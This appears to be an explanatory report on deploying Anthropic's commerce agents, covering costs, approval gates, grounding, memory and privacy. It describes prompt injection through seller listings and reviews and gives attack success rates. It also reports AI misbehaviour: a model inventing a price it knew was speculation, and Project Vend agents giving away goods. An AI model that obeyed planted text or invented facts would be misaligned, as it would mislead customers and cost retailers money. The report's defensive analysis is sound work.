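The table uses the same token counts for every model, although actual counts differ. It also leaves out the separate model that extracts facts for the customer's memory. Hosting on Claude Managed Agents adds 8 cents per hour of running time, or about a tenth of a cent per minute.

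A million such conversations would cost about $72,000 on Sonnet 5.5 with caching and $298,000 without it. If a timestamp made every request miss the cache and write everything again, each conversation would cost 36.5 cents, compared with about 30 cents without caching. When caching works, cache reads make up 91% of the input but only a sixth of the bill, so a retailer saves more by trimming tool results and replies than by shortening the system prompt.

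### Choosing a model by cost per completed task

Shazal and Koen recommend comparing models by cost per completed task, which is the average cost of an attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. The price per token is a poor guide to this cost.

Suppose a difficult request takes Sonnet 5.5 twelve turns and Opus 5.5 six, with the same number of tokens per turn as before. An attempt costs 11.2 cents on Sonnet and 10.7 cents on Opus, even though Opus tokens cost twice as much. If Sonnet completes 75% of these requests and Opus 90%, the cost per completed task is 14.9 cents on Sonnet and 11.8 cents on Opus. The result depends on Opus saving that many turns. On a simple request that takes both models the same number of turns, Sonnet costs half as much and would have to fail more than half the time before Opus became cheaper.

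Haiku 5.5 is so cheap that it would nearly always come out ahead in this comparison, which includes only the model's bill. A failed conversation can also lose the retailer an order. If the retailer makes $10 on an order, losing one more order in every hundred conversations costs it 10 cents per conversation, more than the whole Sonnet bill. Many customers would presumably use the ordinary search box instead of leaving, so the true loss is smaller, but it can easily exceed the difference in token costs.

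To choose a model and effort level, a retailer sets a minimum score on its evals and limits on cost and delay. It needs a delay limit for the slowest 1% of requests as well as for the median, because a smarter model often has its biggest advantage on the slowest requests. It runs all its evals on each option it would consider and weights the results by what its customers ask. Before ruling out a model, it tries a few rounds of prompt changes, because a smaller model usually needs instructions that a larger one can do without. When the results are close, Shazal and Koen would pick the more intelligent option. Anthropic benefits from that choice, but the cost of lost orders gives retailers a reason to make it too.

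### The default models and their successors

The repository used Sonnet 5 for shopping and Opus 5 for merchants. Tenten reported in early September that it also used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract customer memories. Anthropic released successors to all three models within five weeks of the launch.

Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September with input and output prices 20% below those of Opus 5. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that Anthropic estimates the saving on typical workloads at about 40%, because the model also uses fewer tokens. Sonnet 5.5 followed on 28 September. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), it has the same input and output prices as Sonnet 5, runs over 30% faster, and cost up to 30% less per task in the company's own tests. The table above leaves out savings from lower token use,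 so it may understate the advantage of both new models.

Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October, costs 90% less per token than Haiku 4.5 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. The new model splits text into more tokens, which offsets some of that saving. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, measured about 1.25 times as many tokens for the same long prompt.

The method of choosing a model still applies, but the candidates have changed. Shazal and Koen suggest starting with Sonnet for consumer agents and Opus for merchant agents, and Anthropic still recommends Sonnet for most production work. However, in *Claude Haiku 5.5*, Anthropic recommends its new small model for chat, live support and in-app assistants "where speed matters most". A shopping agent is close to that description, so a retailer choosing a model today should include it in the comparison. It is less suited to long exchanges,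 because prices rise fivefold for prompts over 100,000 tokens, and to quick ones, because developers can't turn its reasoning off.

Moving to Sonnet 5.5 can take more work than the configuration change and eval run that Shazal and Koen describe for upgrading to a better model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5* lists five changes that can break code written for Sonnet 5. For example, the new model returns an error if code forces it to call a tool, so a retailer that forces tool calls to make sure product cards appear would have to rewrite that code before switching.

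## Payment and store changes: what the agents cannot do alone

Any model a retailer chooses will sometimes make mistakes, and some of them cost money that is hard to recover. The blueprint therefore lets the model propose an order, refund, price change or marketing campaign, but only a person or a fixed policy in the retailer's own software can carry it out. Minor, reversible actions don't need this step. The shopping agent can put a tent in the cart without asking anyone, since the customer can take it out.

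### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

A retailer could write "never change a price without the manager's approval" in the system prompt. The model would nearly always follow this rule, but Shazal and Koen point to two ways it can fail. One is prompt injection, which is text, often hidden in a listing or review, written to make a model follow someone else's instructions. The other is chance, because a model picks its tokens partly at random. The same request can produce a good output a thousand times and a bad one the next time. If the model broke the rule in one conversation in 10,000, a million conversations would include about 100 unauthorised changes.

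The harness can refuse any tool call, so a rule in its code doesn't depend on the model's output. If the rule requires a recorded approval for every price change, the harness refuses any change without one, whatever led the model to request it. Code can have bugs, but engineers can find and fix them, whereas they can only estimate how often a model will fail to follow its prompt. The prompt still helps by reducing the number of requests the harness has to refuse.

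noze suggests that anyone assessing such an agent should look first for the place where the code prevents a write. A company that can't find one has, in its words, "an agent with a polite request for supervision".

### From the cart to the payment

When the model calls the checkout tool, the app shows the cart with a button that the customer presses to place the order. The retailer's backend gives the agent a fixed list of functions, none of which places an order or charges a card. As long as the retailer doesn't add such a function, even an attacker with complete control of the model's output could not use the agent to charge the customer's card.

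When a retailer uses a hosted checkout, a payment page that another company runs, the retailer's server passes the page's address to the app without sending it through the model, according to Anthropic. This presumably prevents the model from miscopying the address, or a planted instruction from replacing it with a fake one. Shopware's version of the blueprint adds a single-use signed code that expires after 120 seconds, Elogic reports. Shopware's store software verifies the code, takes over the cart and opens the order confirmation page.

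By pressing the button, the customer also approves the cart on the screen, even if the agent described it differently. *Anthropic Open-Sourced Its Commerce Agents*, an informal account of 42 test scenarios in four mock storefronts, describes a travel price in the chat that didn't match the cart's total. A customer who reads the last screen can catch that. In a retail test, the agent met the budget by leaving out essential camping gear. That is harder to catch because a checkout page lists only what is in the cart.

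### What the retailer and the payment companies do

A retailer can use an "agentic payments provider", Anthropic's term for a company that handles payments made through AI agents, instead of its existing checkout. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Debuts Commerce Agent Blueprint With Visa and Mastercard*, the blueprint contains no payment protocol, and no transaction passes through Anthropic. The retailer and its payment provider still have to charge the card, check for fraud, protect card data and pay refunds. A store with a working checkout already does most of this work.

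Visa and Mastercard supply no part of the published code. Their products for AI agents are mainly for a different situation, where the agent pays on the customer's behalf. Many online stores block automated visitors because they are often used for fraud or data collection, so a store that wants to sell to agents needs a way to recognise legitimate ones.

Mastercard's *Developer Playbook on Preparing for Agentic Commerce* says that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol verifies agents cryptographically, which generally means that the agent signs its requests with a secret key and the store checks the signature. American Express has a purchase protection scheme and a developer kit that lets registered agents buy on behalf of cardholders. Mastercard's guide for merchants, *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, says that the company's own system, Agent Pay, includes the customer's identity in requests from certified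 agents. Its introductory guide, *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, tells merchants that most of the changes fall to the card networks, the agents and the banks that issue the cards. The merchant's main task is to stop blocking legitimate agents.

This is relevant only if a retailer lets its own agent pay or lets outside assistants complete purchases in its store, rather than having customers press the order button themselves.

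Leaving the last step to the customer also suits many shoppers. PYMNTS cites its own research, some of it done with the payment processor Worldpay, in which 45% of consumers said they would be comfortable letting an AI agent complete a purchase and 95% had at least one concern. These figures suggest that about half of shoppers would rather place the order themselves. They don't support PYMNTS's conclusion that comfort "thins out fast once money is actually involved", because the 45% figure already refers to completing a purchase, and people can be comfortable with something and still have a concern about it.

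### A price cut, step by step

On the merchant side, the agent's tools for writing to the store produce only staged changes. Suppose a manager asks how to clear last season's tents. The agent finds 300 unsold tents at $200 each and recommends a price of $160.

1. **Staging.** The model calls a pricing tool with the listing's ID and the new price. The harness checks the proposal against the store's limits, such as the largest price move it allows, then stores it under an ID that the server generates. The live price is still $200.
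2. **Preview.** The manager sees a card that shows the proposed change and its effect on the profit margin.
3. **Approval.** The manager approves the change outside the conversation.
4. **Second check.** The harness checks the change against the limits in force at that moment.
5. **Application.** The price changes to $160.

The server-made ID ties the approval to one stored proposal. The tool that applies changes takes an ID and works only if that ID has an approval. If the model could describe the change again at this last step, the manager might approve $160 and the harness might apply $60.

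How the manager approves a change depends on how the retailer runs the agent. With the Messages API, the manager clicks a button in the merchant portal. With the Agent SDK, the manager responds to a confirmation prompt in the console. With Managed Agents, the platform prompts the manager for permission each time the model calls the apply tool.

Anthropic's documentation states, "An approval typed in chat approves nothing." Anything the manager types in the chat reaches the model as text. For "yes, go ahead" to count, the model would have to interpret it and report the approval to the harness, which would put the model in control of its own gate. It might mistake a "fine" that answered a different question for approval of the price cut, or accept a seller's claim that the manager had already agreed. A button press goes from the manager's browser to the retailer's server without passing through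 the model. In the informal test of 42 scenarios, the tester told the merchant agent "I approve this update" and the gate still blocked the update.

The second check matters when time passes between the proposal and the approval. Suppose the store allows price changes of up to 25% on Monday, when the agent stages the 20% cut. On Tuesday head office lowers the limit to 10%. If the manager approves the cut on Wednesday, the harness blocks it.

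Sfiris (2026), in *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce*, tested a broader version of this check in his own software. In seven scenarios, something relevant, such as the price, stock or returns policy, changed after the software had allowed an action. The software blocked all seven actions until it had made a new decision. When Sfiris switched off this second check before the action, an outdated decision went through. He used invented data, so the test shows that the check works as designed but doesn't measure how often a real store would need it.

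Sfiris's software compares all the facts behind a decision with their current values, while the second check that Shazal and Koen describe covers only the limits. If the store sold 280 of the 300 tents before Wednesday, the price cut would no longer make sense, but it might still be within every limit, in which case the manager would have to notice that the stock had changed.

Many companies already require one employee to prepare a sensitive change and another to approve it, a rule known as maker-checker. Shazal and Koen advise sending the agent's proposals through the same process. In Shopware's version, the store software has separate permissions for proposing and approving changes, and the agent's account has only permission to propose. If the approval code in the harness failed, the store would still reject a change that the agent tried to apply.

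### Why limits must apply to the resulting cart

Stores often limit how many of an item one customer can buy, to share out tickets, protect a promotional price or prevent fraud. Suppose the limit is four camping stoves, the customer already has two in the cart, and the model outputs two calls in the same turn that each add two more. A person clicking a button would rarely do this, but an agent may repeat a request, rephrase it or send several at once.

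| What the harness checks | First call | Second call | Stoves in the cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The size of each request | 2 is within the limit | 2 is within the limit | 6 |
| The resulting cart, with both calls running at once | 2 + 2 = 4, allowed | 2 + 2 = 4, allowed | 6 |
| The resulting cart, with one call at a time | 2 + 2 = 4, allowed | 4 + 2 = 6, refused | 4 |

Checking the resulting cart isn't enough if both calls read the cart before either has changed it. Programmers call this a race condition. If q is the quantity in the cart, a the quantity to add and L the limit, the harness has to enforce

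q + a ≤ L,

with a value of q that includes every earlier addition. The blueprint does this by checking the cart as it would be after the write and running the cart writes in each session one at a time.

This ordering applies within a session. A customer who has the store open on a phone and a laptop may have two sessions, so the retailer's own cart or checkout should enforce the limit as well.

The merchant agent has similar caps on price moves, discounts, restock orders and campaign budgets. Under a 25% price cap, the agent could stage a cut from $200 to $150 and, after approval, another from $150 to $112.50. Each cut is within the cap, but together they take 44% off the original price. To prevent this, a retailer has to measure price moves from a fixed reference, such as last month's price, instead of the current price.

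### Staff who approve without reading

The weak point is the person who approves the changes, because a manager who presses the button forty times a day without reading the cards does almost nothing to protect the store.

A more accurate agent can make managers less careful about what they approve. If the agent stages 50 changes a day and one is wrong, a manager who approves everything is right 98% of the time and gets little reminder to read more carefully. Psychologists have studied this tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, called automation bias, since the 1990s, often with simulated flight tasks. People with a usually reliable aid missed problems that the aid had missed, and sometimes followed its advice when their own instruments contradicted it. Store managers may do better because they know their products and rarely have to decide within seconds. But Shazal and Koen give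 no figures on how often staff reject or correct a staged change, so it is hard to tell how much the approval step protects a store in practice.

The blueprint has three partial answers. The first is the preview, which shows the manager the consequences of a change and makes it quicker to check. Shopware's version is more reliable because it sends the change to the store software as a dry run, which alters nothing. The store returns the values before and after, and on approval the harness sends exactly the same change for real. A preview still depends on someone reading it, and omissions are easy to miss. In the informal test, some campaign drafts lacked dates that the agent had supplied, and a manager would have to notice they were missing.

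Hard caps work even if nobody reads the proposals. Suppose the model proposes $16 for the tent instead of $160. With a 25% cap, the harness rejects the proposal before the manager sees it. Without the cap, if the manager carelessly approved the price and the store sold 100 tents, it would take in $14,400 less than intended. At $150, the lowest price the cap allows, the same sales would bring in only $1,000 less.

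The agent cannot change protected fields, such as the regulated fees in the telecom example, even with approval. None of these measures catches a plausible mistake within the limits, such as a 20% price cut on the wrong tent.

A retailer can also require fewer staff approvals. Shazal and Koen say that "a person or a policy" applies a change, although the documentation for the published version requires a person every time. A retailer could add a policy that applies small restocks automatically, which would give managers more time for large price cuts. The policy would need to limit the daily total as well as each order, because many small restocks could add up to a large one.

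Recording who approved each change gives staff another reason to read the previews. commercetools' *Anthropic built the agents. We built the engine to run them on* (2026) points out that a company needs to know who signed off on a huge holiday discount, and that the blueprint leaves permissions and the audit trail to the underlying commerce platform, which is what commercetools sells. To test whether staff read the previews, a retailer could insert a few deliberately bad proposals, which the system would never apply, and count how many of them the staff catch. Airport security uses the same method when it inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans.

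### Project Vend and a store run by Claude

Approval takes staff time, so retailers will want to drop it if the model no longer needs it. The best-known evidence on this comes from an experiment in which Claude ran a small shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month in 2025. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock and answered customers on Slack, an office messaging program. It also set the prices and could change them without approval. Staff from Anthropic's partner Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, restocked the shelves and played the part of the wholesalers.

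The shop lost money. Employees got discount codes by asking for them, and some got goods for free, including a tungsten cube. The model quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. It also missed easy profits, as when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online and the model said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. An employee questioned the staff discount because nearly all the customers were staff. The model then announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

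The blueprint's design would have prevented or limited much of this. The shopping agent, which talks to customers, can't set prices. The merchant agent can propose them, but it takes its requests from staff or sellers. Customers pay at the store's own checkout, so an invented account would do less harm.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The shop now had a customer database, an inventory system that showed what each item had cost, and a web browser for researching suppliers. Anthropic also added locations in New York and London. The model was still given no way to pay for anything itself, so that it would always check with a person before buying. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

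Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period, and employees grew tired of pressing for discounts, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. Anthropic gives much of the credit to a procedure in the new instructions, which told the model to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before making an offer.

Anthropic also tried using a second AI agent as the approver. It gave the shopkeeper a "CEO" that set targets and ruled on requests for lenient treatment of customers. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the CEO approved lenient requests about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects the shop became profitable in spite of the CEO, which used the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses. A retailer that replaces its human approvers with another copy of the model could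 have the same problem.

People caught errors that both agents had missed. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans onion futures. A price cap would not have caught this error, because someone who knew the law had to read the proposal. Another employee claimed without evidence that his part of the company had voted on a name for the CEO. The shopkeeper believed him and ended up announcing that a staff member had been elected CEO. An approval button outside the chat protects against such unsupported claims.

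Anthropic attributes many of the failures to the model being trained to be helpful, which led it to treat customers as a friend would. Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the shop, and they got the agent to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Project Vend probably overstates the danger for a merchant agent, whose users are mostly staff and sellers who want the store to do well. The evidence is also old, because the project used models several generations behind the ones a retailer would use today.

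In a larger experiment in 2026, Andon Labs leased a shop in San Francisco and gave Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, a corporate credit card and the task of opening a store. About five months later, according to an SFGate report quoted by Slashdot, the original $100,000 was down to $60,000 and revenue was far below the cost of running the model. The reporter found almost nothing useful on sale and wrote that people still had to "rubber stamp" the agent's decisions.

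Luna's best-known decision was to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

The store's losses show that approving individual decisions isn't enough to make a business financially sound. Approval may still be useful, since new shops often lose money and a poor choice of stock is hard to spot one order at a time. A retailer deciding whether to relax the rule would get better evidence from its own records than from either experiment. If staff have clearly been reading the previews and have rejected almost none of the agent's restock orders for several months, the retailer could apply small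 restock orders automatically under a policy and keep human approval for prices and campaigns.

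## Product facts, untrusted text and customer memory

Approvals and caps limit what the agents can do, but customers also act on what the shopping agent tells them. Late in a conversation, the model may receive the retailer's instructions, catalogue records, dozens of reviews, a seller's message and a note that the customer can't eat nuts, all as one sequence of tokens. The blueprint therefore needs rules for which of this text the agent may state as fact, which it may act on, and which the retailer may keep for the next visit.

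### Prices, stock and terms come from tool results

A language model can produce a plausible price for almost anything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the blueprint's default shopping model, describes a training task that asked for the total cost of three water heaters as a dollar figure and nothing else. The model had no tool for looking up prices. It wrote in its reasoning that any figure would be speculation, then answered $8,400. Anthropic saw more of this behavior as training went on, mostly in tasks that lacked the information needed to solve them, but the finished model invents facts less often than Sonnet 4.6 did.

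The blueprint requires prices, stock and store terms to come from tool results, a rule engineers call grounding. If no tool has returned a delivery date, the agent should say it doesn't have one. The harness backs up this rule in code by recording every ID the server has issued in the session. The cart and the product cards accept only those IDs.

Suppose the model invents a six-person tent and a product number for it, then tries to add the tent to the cart. The number isn't in the record, so the harness blocks the call before it reaches the retailer's systems. The same check stops the model from showing a card for the tent. The model can still describe the tent in prose, in which case the customer would read about a product they can't buy, which is annoying but costs them no money.

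A customer who pastes a product number from a friend's message gets the same refusal, even if the product exists. The cart accepts the number only after the agent has looked it up and the catalogue has returned it. Product numbers from past orders also count, so a customer can reorder last year's stove. The extra search adds a turn to the conversation, but it stops people from using the chat to reach items that the store's search wouldn't show them, such as a staff offer.

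The merchant agent can likewise change only the listings and campaigns it has read itself, not those that only its analysis subagent has read. If the subagent names forty slow-selling tents, the merchant agent still has to open a tent's listing before it can propose a new price.

The record shows where an ID came from but doesn't identify the person making the request. The backend that commercetools generates for the blueprint includes no caller authentication, so the only information the service has about the person is the session ID it issued. Until the retailer connects sessions to its own login system, an order tool could return another customer's orders even though all the IDs are valid.

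Regulated wording gets stricter treatment. In the telecom example, the server writes the fee disclosures, and the model chooses only which product to disclose. The evals check that the text on the screen matches the approved copy byte for byte. A paraphrase might call a company fee a "tax", which is a different legal claim. Elogic reports that Shopware's version applies the same method to German consumer law. Its server writes the delivery time, the VAT notice and the base price, which is the price per kilogram, litre or similar unit. The model can still pick the wrong plan, and the customer then sees the approved wording for the wrong fee.

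### Errors that grounding cannot fix

If the catalogue lists a $200 tent at $20, the agent will quote $20 and the card will match. In other cases the catalogue is right, but the code that reads it is wrong. The commercetools tutorial warns of several such faults, none of which causes an error message:

- If a discount is active and the code reads the list price, the agent quotes too much.
- A missing stock record means that nobody has entered stock for the product. Code that treats it as zero makes the agent report the product as sold out.
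- A search filter finds nothing if the retailer hasn't marked that attribute as searchable, so a customer who wants a red shirt learns that there are none.

In each case the agent follows its grounding rule but still misinforms the customer. When the agent finds nothing, commercetools advises checking the price and search settings first, then the agent.

The model can also summarise a correct record inaccurately. A "water-resistant" jacket may become "waterproof", or an average of 4.1 stars from six reviews may become "customers love it". The server controls the card but not the sentences around it. This kind of error may also explain the mismatched travel price in *Anthropic Open-Sourced Its Commerce Agents*.

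The model can choose badly even when its facts are correct. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Commerce World*, gave ten models 200 buying and selling tasks each in a simulated market. In one task, Sonnet 5 had to buy a product for at most $140 with at least a year's warranty, and to put quality first. Two products qualified, one at $91 with a quality score of 82 and one at $108 with a score of 96. Sonnet 5 bought the $91 product. The purchase was within its authority and the records were accurate, so no check on IDs or prices would have stopped it.

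Across the ten models, 861 of the 2,000 runs did not get full marks. Fan and colleagues traced 314 of these mainly to missing or wrong evidence, 208 to missing or wrong actions, 159 to poor choices and 122 to actions that were unsafe or that the system rejected. They designed the tasks to cover many abilities, including a group on evidence, so a real store would see different proportions. Still, a retailer that checks only whether its agent stays within its permissions would miss most errors like these.

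### Text written by strangers

On a marketplace, sellers write the listings and customers write the reviews, and some of them would profit if the agent favoured a particular product. Prompt injection works because a model has to infer from the text itself which parts are instructions, whereas an ordinary program keeps commands and data separate.

Shazal and Koen treat everything that the retailer's systems return as untrusted. Listings, reviews, policies, sellers' messages and stored memories all pass through one piece of code, the sanitizer, which does the following:

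1. It removes control characters and characters that change the direction of the text.
2. It neutralises text that imitates a tool call, a turn in the conversation or the harness's own markers.
3. It limits the length, so that one listing can't fill the context.
4. It wraps the result in a fence, which is a pair of markers with a fixed label.

The system prompt then instructs the model that it may report the contents of fenced text but must never act on them. If a review contains both a complaint about leaking seams and an order addressed to the assistant, the agent may pass on the complaint but should ignore the order.

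### How well the defences hold

Recent models resist planted commands much better than older ones. Before Sonnet 5's release, Anthropic and the security firm Gray Swan ran a week-long contest in which experts competed for prizes by attacking several models. Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded 0.19% of the time, compared with 1.41% for Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5's rate was 0.35% in the scenarios where it used tools, which are the closest to a shopping agent. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra protections it builds into its own products. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5, the default merchant model, in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general Gray Swan test of Opus 5, 2.0% of attacks succeeded after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

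An attack that rarely works on a single attempt can still succeed if the attacker keeps trying. With Opus 4.7, Anthropic measured a success rate of about 0.1% for single attempts but 5 to 6% after 100 attempts in which the attacker adapted. The company concludes that protection inside the model "will never be 100% effective". Anthropic's system card adds that real attackers usually don't know the system they are targeting and risk detection if they keep trying. A marketplace seller is in a better position than most attackers, because they can edit their own listing and test the result in the store's chat. An attack that works there may also work on other customers whose agent reads the same listing.

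Most of these tests use planted commands, but a false statement can do as much damage. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, tests both. In one of its 31 marketplace cases, an agent settles a dispute over a damaged item. The order record allows a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence puts it at $1,074.99. Because the agent's instructions make the order record decisive, the buyer has no authority over the amount, and the study counts the buyer's claim as an attack whether or not it contains a command.

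The study ran 1,433 attacks on each of five models and tested seven defences. The table shows average results without a defence and with four of the seven.

| Defence | All attacks that succeeded | Attacks that gave the agent a new goal | Attacks that misstated the current facts | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 15.0% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Marking off outside text | 15.6% | 12.7% | 18.9% | 98.7% |
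| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 6.3% | 15.8% | 98.5% |
| Detecting and removing suspicious text | 6.6% | 2.4% | 12.1% | 98.0% |
| Tracking the source of every value | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Of these defences, marking off outside text is the closest to the blueprint's fence. It helped a little against new goals and not at all against false facts. This is unsurprising, because the rule is not to obey fenced text, and a false claim need not contain an order. The rule also calls for reporting the claim, so an agent that repeats it to the customer is complying. The most effective defence in the table also stopped the agents from doing most of their ordinary work.

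The results may not carry over exactly. The five models include Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 but nothing newer from Anthropic, and the study didn't test the blueprint's sanitizer. Every case also gave the agent a task that fit the planted text, which a real attacker can't arrange. Shazal and Koen publish no success rates for their defence, so a retailer has to measure how well it works by including injection cases in its evals.

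A stricter approach is to keep free text away from the model that takes actions. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes giving that model only restricted types of data, such as numbers, and includes tests on a shopping agent faced with a malicious reviewer. A store could pass on star ratings but not review text. The agent could no longer tell a customer that the seams leak, and a dishonest rating would still get through.

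### What an attacker could still do

Even if a seller's listing takes complete control of the shopping agent's output, the agent can't charge a payment card, add a product by an ID planted in the listing, show a product card with a false price or reword a fee. A merchant agent in the same position could propose a bad price for a listing it had read, but only as a staged change within the store's caps.

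The seller could still influence the recommendation. The agent could praise the seller's tent, leave out a better one and put the seller's in the cart, since the store's own search had issued a valid ID for it. The customer can remove the tent, but only if they notice something is wrong. A marketplace could look for such cases by listing products the agent recommends far more often than their search ranking would predict.

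Restricting which tools the agent can call would not have prevented the inflated refund, because the agent needed the refund tool to do its job and only the amount was wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two defences that check each call against a plan or policy blocked fewer than 10% of the harmful calls. Zhang and colleagues suggest accepting each important value only from a source with the authority to set it. The blueprint already does this for product cards and fee disclosures. A retailer that lets its agent propose refunds could likewise have the server take the amount from the order record.

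Anthropic considers prompt injection especially dangerous when a model can both read private information and take actions. The shopping agent can read a customer's orders and remembered facts. A retailer should therefore think hard before adding a tool that sends emails or opens outside web pages, since either could leak that information.

### How the agent remembers a customer

Shazal and Koen give the example of a shopper who mentions a nut allergy in March and shouldn't have to repeat it in June. So the retailer has to store the allergy and put it back into the context when it's relevant.

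A text file for each customer is enough for a small system. Most retailers outgrow it and use the database they already run, with one short record per fact. For the allergy, the record would hold a key (allergy), a value (nuts), a category (diet) and the session it came from. Ordinary code can use such a record, so the harness could, for example, put a warning on every product whose ingredients include nuts, whatever the model outputs. The warning depends on complete and accurate catalogue data, and a product with no allergen information may still contain nuts.

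A second model writes the records in a separate process. After each turn, or every few turns in a long session, it reads the conversation and adds, updates or deletes facts while the customer carries on. If the shopping agent had a tool for saving facts itself, each save would make the customer wait longer, and the agent would often have to read the existing records first to avoid duplicates. In Anthropic's tests, the agent also missed facts because it had to decide in every turn whether to save something, on top of its other decisions.

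Shazal and Koen report that the separate process recalled 13% more facts on Anthropic's own test suite, apparently compared with the saving tool. They don't say whether this is a relative increase or 13 percentage points. If the tool had caught 70 facts out of 100, the separate process would have caught about 79 under the first reading and 83 under the second. Recall also doesn't measure false memories, so a process that saved every passing remark could score well.

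This second model reads only what the customer and the agent wrote, never tool results. Otherwise, a listing that recommends a snack "for children with nut allergies" could lead it to record an allergy for the customer. A false claim could still reach it through the agent's replies, which often summarise listings and reviews. Its prompt has a rule against saving anything that comes from a listing, but this is again only a rule in a prompt. It therefore makes sense that the sanitizer treats stored memories as untrusted text.

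A planted memory can last for months, so each record is worth checking before it is saved. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends giving every kind of memory a fixed format, with limits on length and permitted values, and sending doubtful entries to a queue for human review. Shazal and Koen also want a validator to check every save, mainly to keep out kinds of data the retailer has decided not to hold.

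The agent reads its memories in three layers:

- A few facts that nearly every request needs, such as the customer's usual store, are always in the context.
- The harness fetches others when the request suggests them, so a search for shoes brings up the customer's size.
- The rest stay in the database until the model calls a lookup tool.

A critical fact such as an allergy belongs in the first layer, even though few requests depend on it.

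The merchant agent stores memories separately for each person, because several employees often share one login. A store manager's agent shouldn't recall what a district manager told it.

### A nut allergy under privacy law

The record that protects the customer is also health data, which many privacy laws treat as especially sensitive. Shazal and Koen set out four duties for retailers but don't compare them with any law. The table compares them with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which covers larger businesses.

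| Duty in the guide | GDPR | CCPA |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which kinds of facts to hold, and enforce the decision in code | A business may hold only what its purpose requires, and needs a special justification for health data | Customers can limit how a business uses sensitive data, including health data |
| Let customers see, correct and delete their facts | Customers have all three rights, and the business normally has one month to respond | Customers have all three rights, and the business normally has 45 days to respond |
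| Set a retention period | A business may keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires | A business must tell customers how long it keeps each kind of data, or how it decides |
| Make memory something each deployment can switch off | No such requirement | No such requirement |

If a customer deletes a saved allergy in the middle of a conversation, the process that writes memories may read the same messages again and put it back. The retailer therefore has to record the deletion as well as remove the fact, and do the same for any saved transcript that mentions the allergy.

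The switch in the fourth duty is useful only if it applies to a customer whichever of the retailer's sites they use. The GDPR covers retailers based elsewhere that offer goods to people in the EU, so turning memory off on European servers isn't enough if a French customer can use the American site.

The four duties don't include consent. Under the GDPR, a shop that wants to remember an allergy would normally need the customer's explicit consent, because the usual justification, that the data is needed for a contract, doesn't cover health data. Washington State's health privacy law, in force since 2024, also requires consent unless the data is necessary for something the customer has requested. Less obvious details can count as health data too. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that they include what customers enter when ordering pharmacy-only medicines online, even if the medicine needs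 no prescription. A note that a customer buys gluten-free bread might therefore also be health data.

Anthropic's documentation describes an agent that remembers what customers ask it to remember. The background process in the guide also picks out facts that customers merely mention. Someone who writes "nothing with nuts, please" wants a suitable cake today and hasn't agreed to a permanent record. They may also be writing about a child or a guest, who hasn't agreed either. The validator could hold back any fact in a health category until the customer presses a save button, which should be outside the chat, as with the merchant agent's approvals.

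## What a retailer still has to build and test

The blueprint leaves many parts to the retailer, including a save button for health data. Anthropic's launch announcement says that a team can have a commerce agent "running in days", while its sales page for the same release describes building and deploying agents, connected to a company's own systems, "in weeks". Both can be true, because an agent can run long before it is ready for customers.

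| Stage | What the agent works with | What success shows | Time reported or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | Sample products on a developer's computer | The code runs | Fifteen minutes to an hour |
| Pilot | The retailer's real catalogue, with a few functions and a small group of users | The agent finds the right products in real data | About four weeks |
| Public service | Every system the agent needs, open to all customers | The agent copes with daily use | "Weeks", according to Anthropic |

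The build times reported in minutes, such as the fifteen that Wix's engineers needed, appear to be for demos. WooCommerce's version also takes about fifteen minutes to go from a fresh copy of the code to a first conversation, according to Banerjee, but that conversation is in an invented store with eight products and nine past orders. Tenten points out that a working demo shows only that the agent loop, the sample data and the screens fit together.

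The four-week schedule comes from a plan by Elogic. Developers run the demo in the first week, connect search and product details in the second, and write evals in the third. In the fourth, they add the cart and open the agent to a small group of customers. The plan is for stores that already pass twelve checks, such as having complete product data and a search engine that other programs can call. Elogic advises stores that fail more than three to repair their platform first. Elogic sells this kind of work, and its plan is a proposal, not a record of a finished project.

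"In days" is therefore fair for a demo, and perhaps for an internal trial that only searches a well-kept catalogue. The sales page's "weeks" is more realistic for a public service, and a store with messy product data could need months. Anthropic urged retailers to go live before their code freeze, the period around the November and December sales when many stop changing their software. A retailer that started on launch day had roughly two months, which was enough time to follow Elogic's plan but not to make many repairs.

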